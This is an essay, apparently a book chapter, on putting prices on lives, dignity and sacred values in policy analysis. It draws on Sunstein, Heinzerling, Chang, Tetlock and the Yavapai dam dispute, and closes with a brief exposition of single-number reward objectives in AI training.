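Analysts price deaths by starting from small risks. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) gives $90 as the most people will pay to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. If 100,000 people face that risk, about one of them will die. Together they would pay 100,000 × $90, or $9 million, to prevent that death, without knowing whose it would be. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. On this measure, a rule that removes the risk for all of them is worth adopting if it costs less than $9 million.

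The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the $9 million figure doesn't measure what anyone's life is worth. It also doesn't apply to large risks. Someone who would accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for $90 might refuse any sum for an even chance of dying. The evidence comes largely from wages, and the $9 million reflects the extra pay that workers demand for riskier jobs (Farber 2014, *Breaking Bad?*). Sunstein admits that a car worker may not know how dangerous the factory is, and that people choose jobs for many reasons besides safety.

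### Winners, losers and income

Adding up everyone's gains and losses amounts to applying a test that the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Because the test compares only sums of money, it suited economists who refused to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

Suppose the council plans to put a waste depot in a rich neighbourhood and is thinking of moving it to a poor one. Each of the 100 rich households would pay £1,000 to have it moved, or £100,000 in total. Each of the 300 poor households would accept it for £250, or £75,000 in total. The move passes the test because the rich could pay the poor £75,000 and still be £25,000 ahead. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and if they don't, three times as many households live beside the depot and get nothing for it. The smell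 may bother a poor household just as much as a rich one, but the poor household accepts less money because £250 makes a bigger difference to it.

Income affects the valuation of the council's promise in the same way. The analyst valued the lost flats at £3 million because that was their worth to the forty households. Richer tenants would probably have put a higher figure on the same flats, so breaking the promise would have looked more expensive, though the promise would have been no more binding.

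A strict measure of willingness to pay would put a lower value on preventing the deaths of poorer people. US agencies avoid this by using one value of a statistical life for rich and poor alike. They are correcting the prices using a standard of equality that doesn't come from those prices.

Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, doesn't treat willingness to pay as final. He imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. They might still gain far more welfare from access than others would lose by paying for it, and a government might want equal opportunity for them even if their gain were not larger. The figure could also change with the question asked. Sunstein (2007), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis Without Analyzing Costs or Benefits*, considers whether courts should ask what disabled employees would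 pay for an adjustment at work or what they would have to be paid to go without it. Their income limits only the first amount. Asking the second question also presumes that they are already entitled to the adjustment, so choosing between the questions means deciding who has the right before measuring anything.

### Five cents a visit

The US Justice Department faced this problem in 2010, when it revised its standards for accessible buildings. Two of the most expensive changes required more space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. Under the old standards, many wheelchair users couldn't move onto the toilet from the side, the method rehabilitation therapists regularly teach. These users had to ask for help, bring someone with them or stay away.

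The analysts priced the time that users would save. For rooms with doors that open outwards, a panel of experts estimated a saving of five and a half minutes a visit. The analysts valued that time at just under $10 an hour, or about 90 cents a visit, and on that basis the change cost more than it was worth. According to the Department of Justice's overview of the analysis, the priced benefits covered only what disabled people gained by using the buildings, not relief from embarrassment and segregation.

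The department then calculated how much the missing benefits would have to be worth for the change to break even. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* (2010) gives the figures:

| | Doors opening outwards | Doors opening inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost not covered by priced benefits | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Yearly uses by people who benefit | 677 million | 8.7 million |
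| Break-even value per use | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The department concluded that people would value safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at well over 5 cents a visit. For wheelchair users, it thought $2.20 a visit was about right but probably too low.

The second threshold is more than forty times the first, although needing a stranger's help in the toilet is just as humiliating when the door opens inwards. The thresholds differ because those rooms cost more to alter and fewer people benefit. They therefore measure the cost of avoiding the humiliation, and anyone can use them without believing that dignity is worth 5 cents. Officials still had to judge whether its value exceeded the threshold. They relied on what they called their "experience and informed judgment", so the arithmetic made the decision easier without translating dignity into money. Hardly anyone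 would dispute their answer at 5 cents. At $50, they could have used the calculation to see what they were giving up, but they would still have had to decide whether dignity was worth that much.

### Pricing the prevention of rape

The Department of Justice went further in 2012, when it set national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and youth detention centres. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year and estimated that more than 209,400 people had been victims in 2008. For the most serious category of abuse, it valued preventing one adult from becoming a victim at $310,000 by one method and $480,000 by another. Using its preferred methods, it calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, or less than 1 per cent.

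The $310,000 came from a survey about crime in general. Interviewers asked people whether they would vote for a proposal requiring each household in their community to pay a certain amount to prevent one in ten crimes of a given kind. The economist Mark Cohen and colleagues estimated from the answers that communities would pay about $237,000 to prevent one rape, and the department adjusted that figure for inflation. The survey didn't define rape or mention prisons. The $480,000 came from adding up the harm to a victim, with pain and suffering valued mainly from jury awards.

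The department also had to decide whether to change the survey figure because the victims were prisoners. Some members of the public might pay less to protect them, but the department refused to lower the figure, because Congress had passed the law partly to counter the habit of taking prison rape for granted. One organisation wanted the figure doubled, because the state has a special responsibility for people it locks up. This responsibility resembles the council's duty to its own tenants. The department accepted that prison rape has a constitutional dimension that other rapes lack, but left the figure alone because it had no data from which to calculate an increase. It therefore rejected the decrease for a moral reason and the increase for lack of data.

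In *Cost-Benefit Jumps the Shark*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked the Justice Department's attempt to put a monetary value on preventing prison rape. She argued that asking what victims would pay to avoid rape, or accept in exchange for it, treats a violent crime as a market transaction and leaves out the coercion that makes it rape. Congress had told the department to work towards eliminating prison rape, and its only restriction was that the standards not impose "substantial additional costs". They easily met that condition, adding less than 1 per cent to prison spending. The department never used its monetary values to justify choosing one standard over another, and Heinzerling concluded that the rule would have been the same without them.

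Her description fits the second figure better than the first. The department did describe the $480,000 as an estimate of what a victim would accept as compensation. But the $310,000 came from households, not victims, deciding how much tax to pay for crime prevention, a question voters and legislators can't avoid. Her objection about coercion still applies to both figures, because a price for preventing a rape, however high, doesn't distinguish the rape from an accident that people would pay the same amount to prevent.

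Sunstein argues that putting a price on human goods needn't imply that they are the same kind of thing. He agrees that they differ in kind and that nobody could fully understand them by measuring them in money. People spend particular amounts on their children, their health and their own dignity without equating them. He says monetary values are meant to help officials make sensible trade-offs and to let others check whether they are consistent. He accepts that explicit calculation is sometimes wrong. Someone planning a last holiday with a dying spouse, he writes, couldn't work out its monetary value without thinking about the spouse in a way that conflicts with love.

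Sunstein defends a translation of values into prices that preserves the verdict, and Heinzerling objects that it doesn't preserve the reasons. The two positions are compatible until somebody uses the price as the reason. The Department of Justice (2012) didn't do so when it published its rule on sexual abuse in prisons. It wrote that people had for too long taken abuse in prisons less seriously than abuse outside, and that sexual abuse is not a punishment for crime.

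Even as a guide to trade-offs, the analysis had weaknesses. Farber points out that the prices imply that someone would take a job with an extra one-in-a-hundred chance each year of being forcibly raped for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular reason to believe this. He also notes that when the standards passed the break-even test so easily, several people asked the department to make them stricter. It declined, for reasons Farber finds dubious. A break-even test shows only whether a proposal is better than doing nothing. If preventing a rape is worth $310,000 or more, the department should have kept tightening the standards until the next improvement cost more than it was worth.

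### Surveys that may create the values they measure

Cohen's survey uses contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a benefit and ask people what they would pay for it. Economists use this method mainly for things that nobody buys. Someone who will never visit a rainforest may still want it to survive, and economists call the amount that person would pay to save it the rainforest's existence value.

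The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people across the United States for the state government. They described a plan to use escort ships to prevent another such spill over the next ten years, and asked each person whether they would vote for it if it meant a one-time tax of a stated amount. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Multiplied by roughly 91 million households, that came to $2.8 billion, almost all of it from people who had never seen the area and didn't expect to visit.

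Exxon paid for research that questioned such results. In the best-known experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. The first group was told that the plan would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only a tenth more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

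If people valued each bird, even if they valued each additional one less, the averages should have differed much more. Farber reports Sunstein's view that respondents may be "purchasing moral satisfaction", paying to feel that they have helped, which costs the same however many birds there are. On this view, the $80 measures how much people like to support a good cause, so multiplying it by the number of households doesn't give the value of the birds.

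Defenders of the method blamed the experiment's design. The researchers had stopped people in shopping malls and asked them to name a figure, which is harder than voting on a stated tax. They had also told the three groups that the birds made up much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the population, so anyone who went by the percentages would have seen a small problem each time. Many later surveys found that people say they would pay more for larger benefits, although often not much more. In 1993 a government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that carefully designed surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court, and recommended testing whether the answers change with the scale of the damage.

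This answers the charge that the replies are meaningless, but it doesn't show that people had a value in mind before the interview. Hardly anyone has a prior view on what 20,000 waterfowl are worth. A respondent who thinks carefully during an interview may form a reasonable one, as jurors form a view of a case they had never heard of. But then the figure doesn't translate an earlier judgment, and it will depend on what the interviewer chose to describe. Farber's best argument for surveys is that if nobody asks the public, an official will guess, and Farber sees no reason to trust an official's guess about the value of a sea otter more than a bus driver's.

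Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, argue that people suffer a real loss when the government ignores their moral commitments, and that agencies should measure this loss by willingness to pay. But they say that preventing the loss is not the main reason to protect moral values. If a million people would each pay $10 to prevent cruelty to animals in another country, the $10 million measures how much the cruelty bothers those people, but the animals would suffer just as much if nobody had heard about it.

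### The price in every decision

The strongest argument for pricing is that officials can't avoid it. Sunstein writes that they will spend a specific amount on each goal whether or not they state a figure. If an agency rejects a rule that would cost $5 million and save one life, it has decided that something else was a better use of $5 million. Refusing to state the figure doesn't protect the person who dies, and it makes it harder to notice that another agency is spending $50 million to save one life, or that a third has turned down the chance to save one for $50,000.

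Tammy Tengs and colleagues showed in 1995 how large such differences can be. They collected published estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Tengs and John Graham later calculated that moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones could save about 60,000 more lives a year for the same total cost.

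Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman replied that most of the environmental measures in that calculation had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect. If the government rejects a measure that costs $1 billion per year of life saved, we can infer only that it valued a year of life at less than that. The $2.8 million figure is the median cost of a list of toxin controls, which doesn't show that any agency was willing to pay that much.

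Even a measure that an agency does adopt gives only a lower limit on how much the agency values the result. Suppose the council gives up the £1 million net gain from the sale to keep its promise to the forty households. An analyst may say that it valued its word at £1 million or more, since it might also have given up £3 million. But that inference may be wrong, because the council might have misread the developer's offer, or kept its word only because its lawyers expected to lose in court. When several bodies share a decision, perhaps none of them accepted the trade-off that the outcome implies. Congress may have written the law, an agency the rule and a judge the deadline, each without knowing the final cost.

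An implied price is therefore often not a value that anyone held, but it can still be a good reason to reconsider. An official may have a good explanation for spending a hundred times as much to save a life under one rule as under another. For instance, some of the people protected may have accepted the risk, while others had it forced on them by a factory next door. If the official can't find any such difference, money is going to the wrong place and people are dying because of it. This is a reason to calculate what each option costs and achieves, but it doesn't establish that a single price per life should settle every case, because the factory's neighbours may have a claim that people who accepted the risk don't have.

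### Effects without a number

US practice on discounting and income weighting has changed several times in three years. In 2003 the White House budget office issued Circular A-4, the main guidance to agencies, which told them to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In November 2023 the office replaced it with a version that lowered the standard rate to 2 per cent, at which $1 million in 40 years counts as about $453,000 today. The new version also allowed agencies to give more weight to a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person. If the rich households near the proposed depot had four times the income of the poor ones, the suggested formula would have counted each pound lost by the poor as about seven pounds lost by the rich. The poor households' £75,000 would then have become more than £500,000, and the depot would have stayed where it was. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the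 office to withdraw the 2023 version and bring back the one from 2003.

The 2003 guidance tells agencies to use professional judgment about effects that nobody can price, and to do a break-even analysis if those effects are likely to be important. It warns that the option with the largest priced benefit isn't always best. Agencies have sometimes acted on this. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although in its main estimates the cameras would cost at least $546 million and bring priced benefits of at most $396 million. Sunstein reports the department's reasons: many of the victims are very young children, the driver is sometimes the child's parent, and the standard value of a statistical life doesn't include what that parent goes through afterwards.

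But an effect without a number can also be ignored. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. The agency said that its earlier estimates had suggested more precision than the science supported, and that it would still consider health without putting a dollar value on it. Zhang's (2026) headline was blunter: *EPA Will No Longer Consider Lives Saved in Pollution Rules*. In September the agency repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. *EPA Carbon Repeal*, by the journalist Olivia Greene (2026), notes that the agency didn't quantify how the extra air pollution would affect people's health. Outside researchers did, and one study she cites projects about 1,910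 more cases of asthma in 2035 than under the old standards. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will mean about $780 billion in lost benefits, in addition to the damage to the climate.

Uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving out a price altogether. An agency that isn't sure whether cleaner air is worth $10 billion or $50 billion can publish both figures. If it publishes neither, but prints what companies will save from the repeal of a clean-air rule, the total will favour repeal whatever the health effects are. Many critics of pricing want agencies to describe health and dignity in their own terms. An agency's promise to consider health without pricing it sounds similar, but it protects health only if officials are willing to let a description outweigh a dollar figure.

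Officials faced the same kind of gap in the camera rule and the power plant repeal, and they used their judgment to reach opposite results. Break-even analysis limits that judgment a little, because an agency has to state what it would need to believe to justify its decision. To limit it further, Sunstein suggests comparing the missing value with one that agencies have already priced. He says it would be extravagant to value wheelchair access above a human life. Farber replies that such comparisons depend on framing. Most people would say that a slight improvement in a lake's water is worth less than $9 million. But they might also agree to pay 25 cents to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of it. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, that comes to more than $9 million a year.

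Farber would look to the law instead. If the numbers don't settle a question, an agency can ask what Congress was trying to achieve and favor the option that serves that goal. For prison rape, this gives a clear answer about whether to act, since the purpose is in the Act's title, but much less guidance on how many extra guards to hire.

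## Refusing a price and deciding without a common unit

An official deciding how many guards to hire is willing to weigh safety against money, but some people think certain goods should never be weighed against money. If someone offered you a million dollars to end a close friendship, you might feel insulted and refuse without working out what the friendship was worth. Some philosophers think responses like these make friendship and money incommensurable. They call this constitutive incommensurability because, in their view, refusing the comparison is part of being a friend.

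### Friends and money

Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. Friends refuse to give each other up for money and are indignant at the suggestion that they might. Someone who lacks these responses can't be a friend.
2. The responses express a high regard for friendship, so they must rest on a belief about how friendship compares with money.
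3. That belief can't be that friendship is worse than money, or equally good. It can't be that friendship is better either, because then people would gladly pay cash for a friend, and they wouldn't.
4. Friends must therefore believe that friendship and money are incomparable.

Raz knew that people leave their friends behind for better-paid jobs, but he distinguished this from taking cash to stop seeing a friend. He thought people may balance work and friendship as they like, because both are parts of a life, whereas taking the cash symbolises disloyalty. He made the same point about an offer of money to leave one's spouse for a month. He thought people who put money first are not mistaken but incapable of having friends. On his view, whether money and friendship are comparable therefore depends on whether a person takes part in friendship.

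Chang replies that a friend can surely believe a friendship is worth more than two packs of bubble gum. She also imagines someone who has never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable, and who then decides on philosophical grounds that they are. This decision doesn't show that the person never had any friends. Incomparability is also an odd way to express high regard, because if friendship is incomparable with money, money is just as incomparable with friendship. People who call a friendship "incomparable" usually mean that it is far better than the alternatives.

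Chang also rejects the third step. Friendship grows out of care and shared history, which nobody can sell, so people don't buy friends. If God offered a lonely yacht owner a past shared with a friend in exchange for the yacht, the owner might well accept. Someone could also refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one because they rank avoiding a cash exchange first, having the friend second and having the money third. Raz accepted that this ranking fits people's choices, but denied that it describes how they value friendship, since most people don't think those who choose money are acting against reason. Chang thinks those who choose money sometimes are acting against reason. For example, someone who has every necessity but no friends, and could acquire friends as easily as luxuries, would be making a mistake by choosing the luxuries.

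These replies largely refute the claim that friends must hold a particular belief about comparability. They weaken Raz's starting point, that selling a friend betrays the friendship, much less. The ranking that puts avoiding a cash exchange first gives the right verdicts only because whoever wrote it already knew that such an exchange is an insult, much as the analyst had to know that taking the last apple is rude.

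Chang herself proposes that some friendships are "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning better than that sum and any larger one. This needn't be true of every friendship. Her example is a stilted friendship with the local butcher, which has some value but less than a million dollars' worth of goods. A utility function can represent her view the same way it can represent the council's rule that no saving makes up for leaving a household without a flat.

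### Comparisons with no purpose

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from a theory about value in general. On her account, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it. A judgment that one good is better overall than another is therefore true or false only if it could guide someone's attitudes or actions. Anderson describes three situations in which it couldn't. Ranking every work of art in the world would be tedious and pointless. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than rank the options. And some goods play such different parts in people's thinking that comparing their overall value is incoherent. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owed to each person rather than try to measure a life and a friendship on one scale.

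Chang answers the first point with a youth art contest whose finalists are a bad poem and some subway graffiti. The judge has to compare them, even if doing so may sound silly in the abstract. On the second point, Chang replies that a person who is free to choose a dessert on a whim may still have good reason to compare the nutritional content. Anderson could reply that the judge and the diner are making limited comparisons for a particular purpose and don't need to know which option is better overall. But a judge who counts artistic merit as one consideration among several still has to reach a decision.

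Chang's answer to the third point matters more for policy. She argues that Anderson has added conditions that comparison doesn't require. Two things can be compared without a common unit, as when we judge a close friendship better than a stick of gum. Comparing options also doesn't commit anyone to maximising a quantity or judging acts by their consequences. The person with the dying mother could conclude that the duty to her is stronger, which is a comparison. Anderson is still right that the person would reach this conclusion by thinking about obligations.

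### What happens when researchers name a price

Psychologists call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, so its members refuse to trade it for ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, such as money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) drew on Raz to predict that people would condemn someone merely for thinking about a taboo trade-off.

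In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or use the money for better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, aged six. Some participants read that Robert decided easily and quickly, and others read that he found the decision hard and took a long time. All participants then rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

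| Robert's decision | Easy and quick | Hard and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny and spent the $1,000,000 | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Used the money for other hospital needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between the two boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People were much more outraged when Robert saved Johnny after long thought than when he did so at once, although the child lived either way. When he chose between two children, people judged him more favourably if he had thought for a long time. Participants who had read about the taboo choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. The researchers interpret this partly as the participants' way of cleansing themselves after being exposed to a forbidden thought.

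The difficulty of the comparison doesn't explain these reactions, since people compare apples with oranges in shops without feeling ashamed, as Tetlock and colleagues point out. But people differ over which values are sacred, and their views can change. In another of the group's experiments, proposals to buy and sell things such as votes, organs and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists, but hardly outraged libertarians. Opposition to selling organs also softened when people became convinced that sales would save lives and that the poor would get help to buy organs. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's choice could easily be redescribed this way, because better equipment might save other children.

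In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some were absolutists, who rejected any compromise on an issue however much their people stood to gain. These included the 46 per cent of settlers who would never give up any of the "Land of Israel", and the 54 per cent of students who held this view about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

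The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups and described a different hypothetical peace deal to each. For example, one group of settlers read that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in return for peace. A second group read the same terms, plus $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third group read the first group's terms, plus a commitment by the Palestinians to give up their right of return, which is sacred to them.

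The money made settlers who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Palestinian absolutists reacted the same way to similar incentives. Symbolic concessions instead cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Participants didn't become more confident that anyone would carry out the deal successfully, so an expected practical gain doesn't seem to explain the change.

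A negotiator who assumed that each extra dollar made an offer more attractive would therefore have made things worse. This doesn't refute utility theory, because "giving up land for peace" and "selling the land" can count as different outcomes. The answers also came from surveys about imaginary deals, and someone who says that no benefit would be enough might act differently if offered a real treaty.

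Neither experiment shows whether the refusals are justified. People can be outraged by a comparison that is sensible, as Robert's may have been, and calm about one that ought to shock them. Paying a substitute to do one's military service was acceptable during the American Civil War and taboo by the First World War, but the change in attitudes doesn't show which generation was right.

### The land at Fort McDowell

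A dispute in Arizona shows what people may be refusing when they refuse a price. The US Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. *Waters Resist* traces the proposal to 1947, and High Country News reports that Congress approved the dam in 1968 as part of a large water project. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. In 1976 the community voted 144 to 57 against a settlement that included about $40 million.

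The sociologist Wendy Espeland studied the decision in *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994), after working for a year as a social analyst on the bureau's investigation. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to compare the environmental effects of their plans with those of alternatives, including doing nothing. It also told agencies to consider values that nobody had yet quantified. They responded with a surge of research on how to quantify those values, though the law didn't require them to put every effect on one scale.

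The bureau's planners listed what each plan would do, such as prevent floods, store water, destroy habitat or move the Yavapai, and rated these effects so that they could compare the plans. The older engineers wanted the dam, but many of the planners were younger staff who wanted decisions to be more democratic and saw the method as a way to make sure that the Yavapai's interests counted.

Many Yavapai objected to the way the method described them. It treated their attachment to the land as one group's preference, which a large enough benefit to other people could outweigh. A Yavapai teenager told Espeland, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." When the Yavapai said the land wasn't for sale, some officials thought they were holding out for more money.

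The Yavapai's history with the government made the offer worse. In the 1870s the government had promised them that they could stay at Camp Verde for ever. They dug a five-mile irrigation ditch there with sharpened sticks, buckets and spoons, and could almost feed themselves. In February 1875 soldiers marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through the mountains to another reservation, and many died on the way. In September 1981 nearly 100 residents of Fort McDowell walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, and called their protest the second Trail of Tears. Even an enormous valuation of the land could have left out the fact that the government had already broken one promise of a permanent home.

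In November 1981 the interior secretary, James Watt, chose a plan without the Orme Dam. Espeland (2002), in *Lessons learned from a small native American community*, calls the outcome a great political victory for the residents. The method they disliked probably helped them, because the search for alternatives produced other ways to control floods and store water. Officials could therefore justify dropping the dam without accepting what the Yavapai said about their land.

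The Yavapai had no trouble ranking their options. They thought staying was better than taking the money, and voted that way, but they refused to treat the choice as a sale. An analyst could reproduce their verdict by assigning the land a very high price, but that would describe them as willing to sell for enough money.

Espeland and Mitchell Stevens drew on the case in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). Commensuration means comparing different things by a common measure, such as prices or exam marks. It turns differences in kind into differences in amount, so people have less to take in and can compare things that once seemed unrelated. They can also easily treat whatever the measure leaves out as irrelevant. Commensuration can help people whom others overlook, as when economists estimate what unpaid housework is worth. But people may call something incommensurable to express what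 it means to be a parent, a friend or a Yavapai, and an analyst who measures it anyway contradicts them.

### Calculation in kind

A government that decides not to put everything on one scale still has to choose a plan. The philosopher and economist Otto Neurath, who briefly ran a planning office in Bavaria in 1919, argued that a socialist economy could do without money in its calculations. Planners would describe a few complete plans in kind, listing things such as hours of work, tons of coal, housing and illness, and people would judge each plan as a whole.

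Suppose two mills could produce the same amount of paper. One would need 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other 300 workers and 40 tons. Neurath thought the choice between them depended partly on what people expected and partly on what they cared about. People who thought water or solar power would soon replace coal could burn it freely and spare the workers, while people who feared later generations would freeze without it might save coal and work harder. Neurath saw no way to reduce these considerations to a common unit.

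Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that planners without market prices couldn't calculate at all. Suppose they are choosing between two railway routes, one of which needs more steel and the other more labour. Steel and labour both have thousands of other uses. When business owners bid against each other for steel and labour, the prices reflect what each is worth in those other uses, so a builder can compare the total costs of the routes without knowing what the uses are. Planners who know only the tons of steel and hours of labour can't tell which route wastes more.

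Mises granted that a calculation in money leaves out the beauty of a waterfall that a power station would spoil. He didn't think this mattered much, because people can value beauty, health or honour directly and use prices to see what they would have to give up. He and Neurath therefore disagreed less about things like the waterfall than about materials like steel. The shortages and waste in planned economies support Mises about steel, since no committee can judge thousands of materials by considering each as a whole. But future generations can't bid for coal, so its price may not reflect their needs, and Neurath was right that somebody has to consider those needs separately.

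### Comparing without an overall scale

Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill took up Neurath's side of the debate in *Weak Comparability of Values as a Foundation for Ecological Economics* (1998). They distinguish two views:

- Strong comparability: a single comparative term, such as "more valuable", ranks all the options. The ranking may be cardinal or merely ordinal.
- Weak comparability: no single term ranks all the options, but people can still compare them in particular respects and choose rationally by using their judgment.

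On the second view, a place can be a good habitat and a poor farm, and there may be no further fact about how good it is as a place. Dorr and colleagues would say that places can always be ranked by which is "better overall", but that because "better" is vague, a planner would still have to choose among several rankings.

Multi-criteria methods put weak comparability into practice. Suppose the council has four plans for the forty households, with these invented figures:

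| Plan | Households housed within a mile of their old homes | Cost (£ million) | Months until the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the estate | 40 | 9 | 36 |
| Share the site with the developer | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Share the site, building in phases | 30 | 7 | 30 |
| Build across town | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The council can reject the phased plan without weighting the criteria, because the other shared plan houses as many people nearby, costs less and finishes sooner. None of the three remaining plans is at least as good as another on every criterion. If the council has no further view about how the criteria compare, Sen's rule would permit all three, since it allows choosing any option that no other beats. Sen supports the rule with the story of the donkey that couldn't rank two haystacks and starved between them, although either would have been better than neither.

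The council could narrow the choice with an outranking method, the kind Bernard Roy developed in France in the 1960s. In a simple version, one plan outranks another if it is at least as good on most of the criteria and not unacceptably worse on any. Suppose the council considers a plan unacceptably worse if it houses over 15 fewer households nearby than the other. Sharing the site then outranks rebuilding, because it is cheaper and faster and houses only 10 fewer. Building across town is the cheapest and fastest, but it houses at least 30 fewer than either of the other plans, so it outranks neither. No plan outranks sharing the site or building across town, so the council has to choose between those two by argument.

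### Whether the weights are only hidden

An economist will object that the council's method still uses weights. The ranking depends heavily on the limit of 15 households. Without any limit, building across town would outrank every other plan, and with a limit of five, sharing would no longer outrank rebuilding. The council also gave cost and delay one vote each, although part of the cost may be rent on temporary flats during the delay, which would count the delay twice. And if the council chooses sharing over building across town, it spends £2 million more to keep 30 households near their old homes, so it appears to value keeping each household there at £67,000 or more.

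The objection is even stronger against the common multi-criteria method of scoring each plan from 0 to 100 on every criterion and averaging the scores. If the best figure on each criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0 and all criteria count equally, building across town wins with 66.7 to sharing's 61.7. Suppose we add a plan that nobody would choose, identical to rebuilding except that it costs £14 million. The worst cost is now £14 million instead of £9 million, so each extra million lowers a plan's cost score by 10 points instead of 20. Sharing rises to 68.3 and wins. The added plan changed what the weight on cost meant, even though the weight itself stayed the same.

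A council can reduce this problem by fixing the scales in advance and testing a range of weights. On the original scales, sharing scores highest whenever nearby housing gets between 37.5 and about 69 per cent of the weight and cost and delay split the rest equally. A councillor who would give nearby housing 40 per cent and one who would give it 60 can therefore support the same plan without agreeing on a price for staying near home. Tenants can also apply their own weights to the table, which they couldn't do with a single total.

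Boot gives a reason to doubt that this will always be enough. Sen thinks people can decide sensibly as long as their priorities are clear enough, and Boot replies that unclear priorities are the problem. The choice is easy when one value plainly matters more, as basic liberties do compared with extra wealth in a society that already has enough, or when one option's advantage is trivial. In other cases, reason may not determine how much weight to give each value, and if it doesn't, a method that produces a single answer must get its weights from somewhere else.

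*Realms of Value* (2006), a study of conflict over the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument in Utah, recommends collaborative discussion to take account of different kinds of value without a common measure, though it acknowledges practical and theoretical difficulties. People with time and confidence tend to speak most at meetings, and their influence is harder to check than a number in a table.

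In 2022 the member governments of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) endorsed this broader approach when they approved an assessment of how people value nature. The assessment distinguishes instrumental values, such as timber, from intrinsic values, which don't depend on human use, and relational values, such as the Yavapai's ties to their land. It identifies more than 50 valuation methods and recommends choosing among them to suit the decision and the people it affects. Yet of the valuation studies it reviewed, 74 per cent concentrated on instrumental values and only 6 per cent on relational ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of published studies reported that anyone had used their results in a decision.

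## Single-number objectives in AI systems

The standard methods for training AI systems adjust a system to make one number, its scalar objective, as large as possible. Developers therefore usually have to combine different considerations into that number, whereas a council comparing building plans can keep housing, cost and delay separate until it votes. If the objective leaves out something that matters, training does not correct a system that ignores it.

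### Goals as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so rewards of 2, 0 and 4 on successive steps are worth 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 4, or 5.24, at the start.

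The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, called reward. This reward hypothesis treats reward as a quantitative language in which any goal can be stated. Silver, Singh and colleagues went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel might maximise how long it survives, for example, and a kitchen robot how healthily its user eats. They accepted that an agent can have several objectives, but said that one reward could represent a weighted combination of them.

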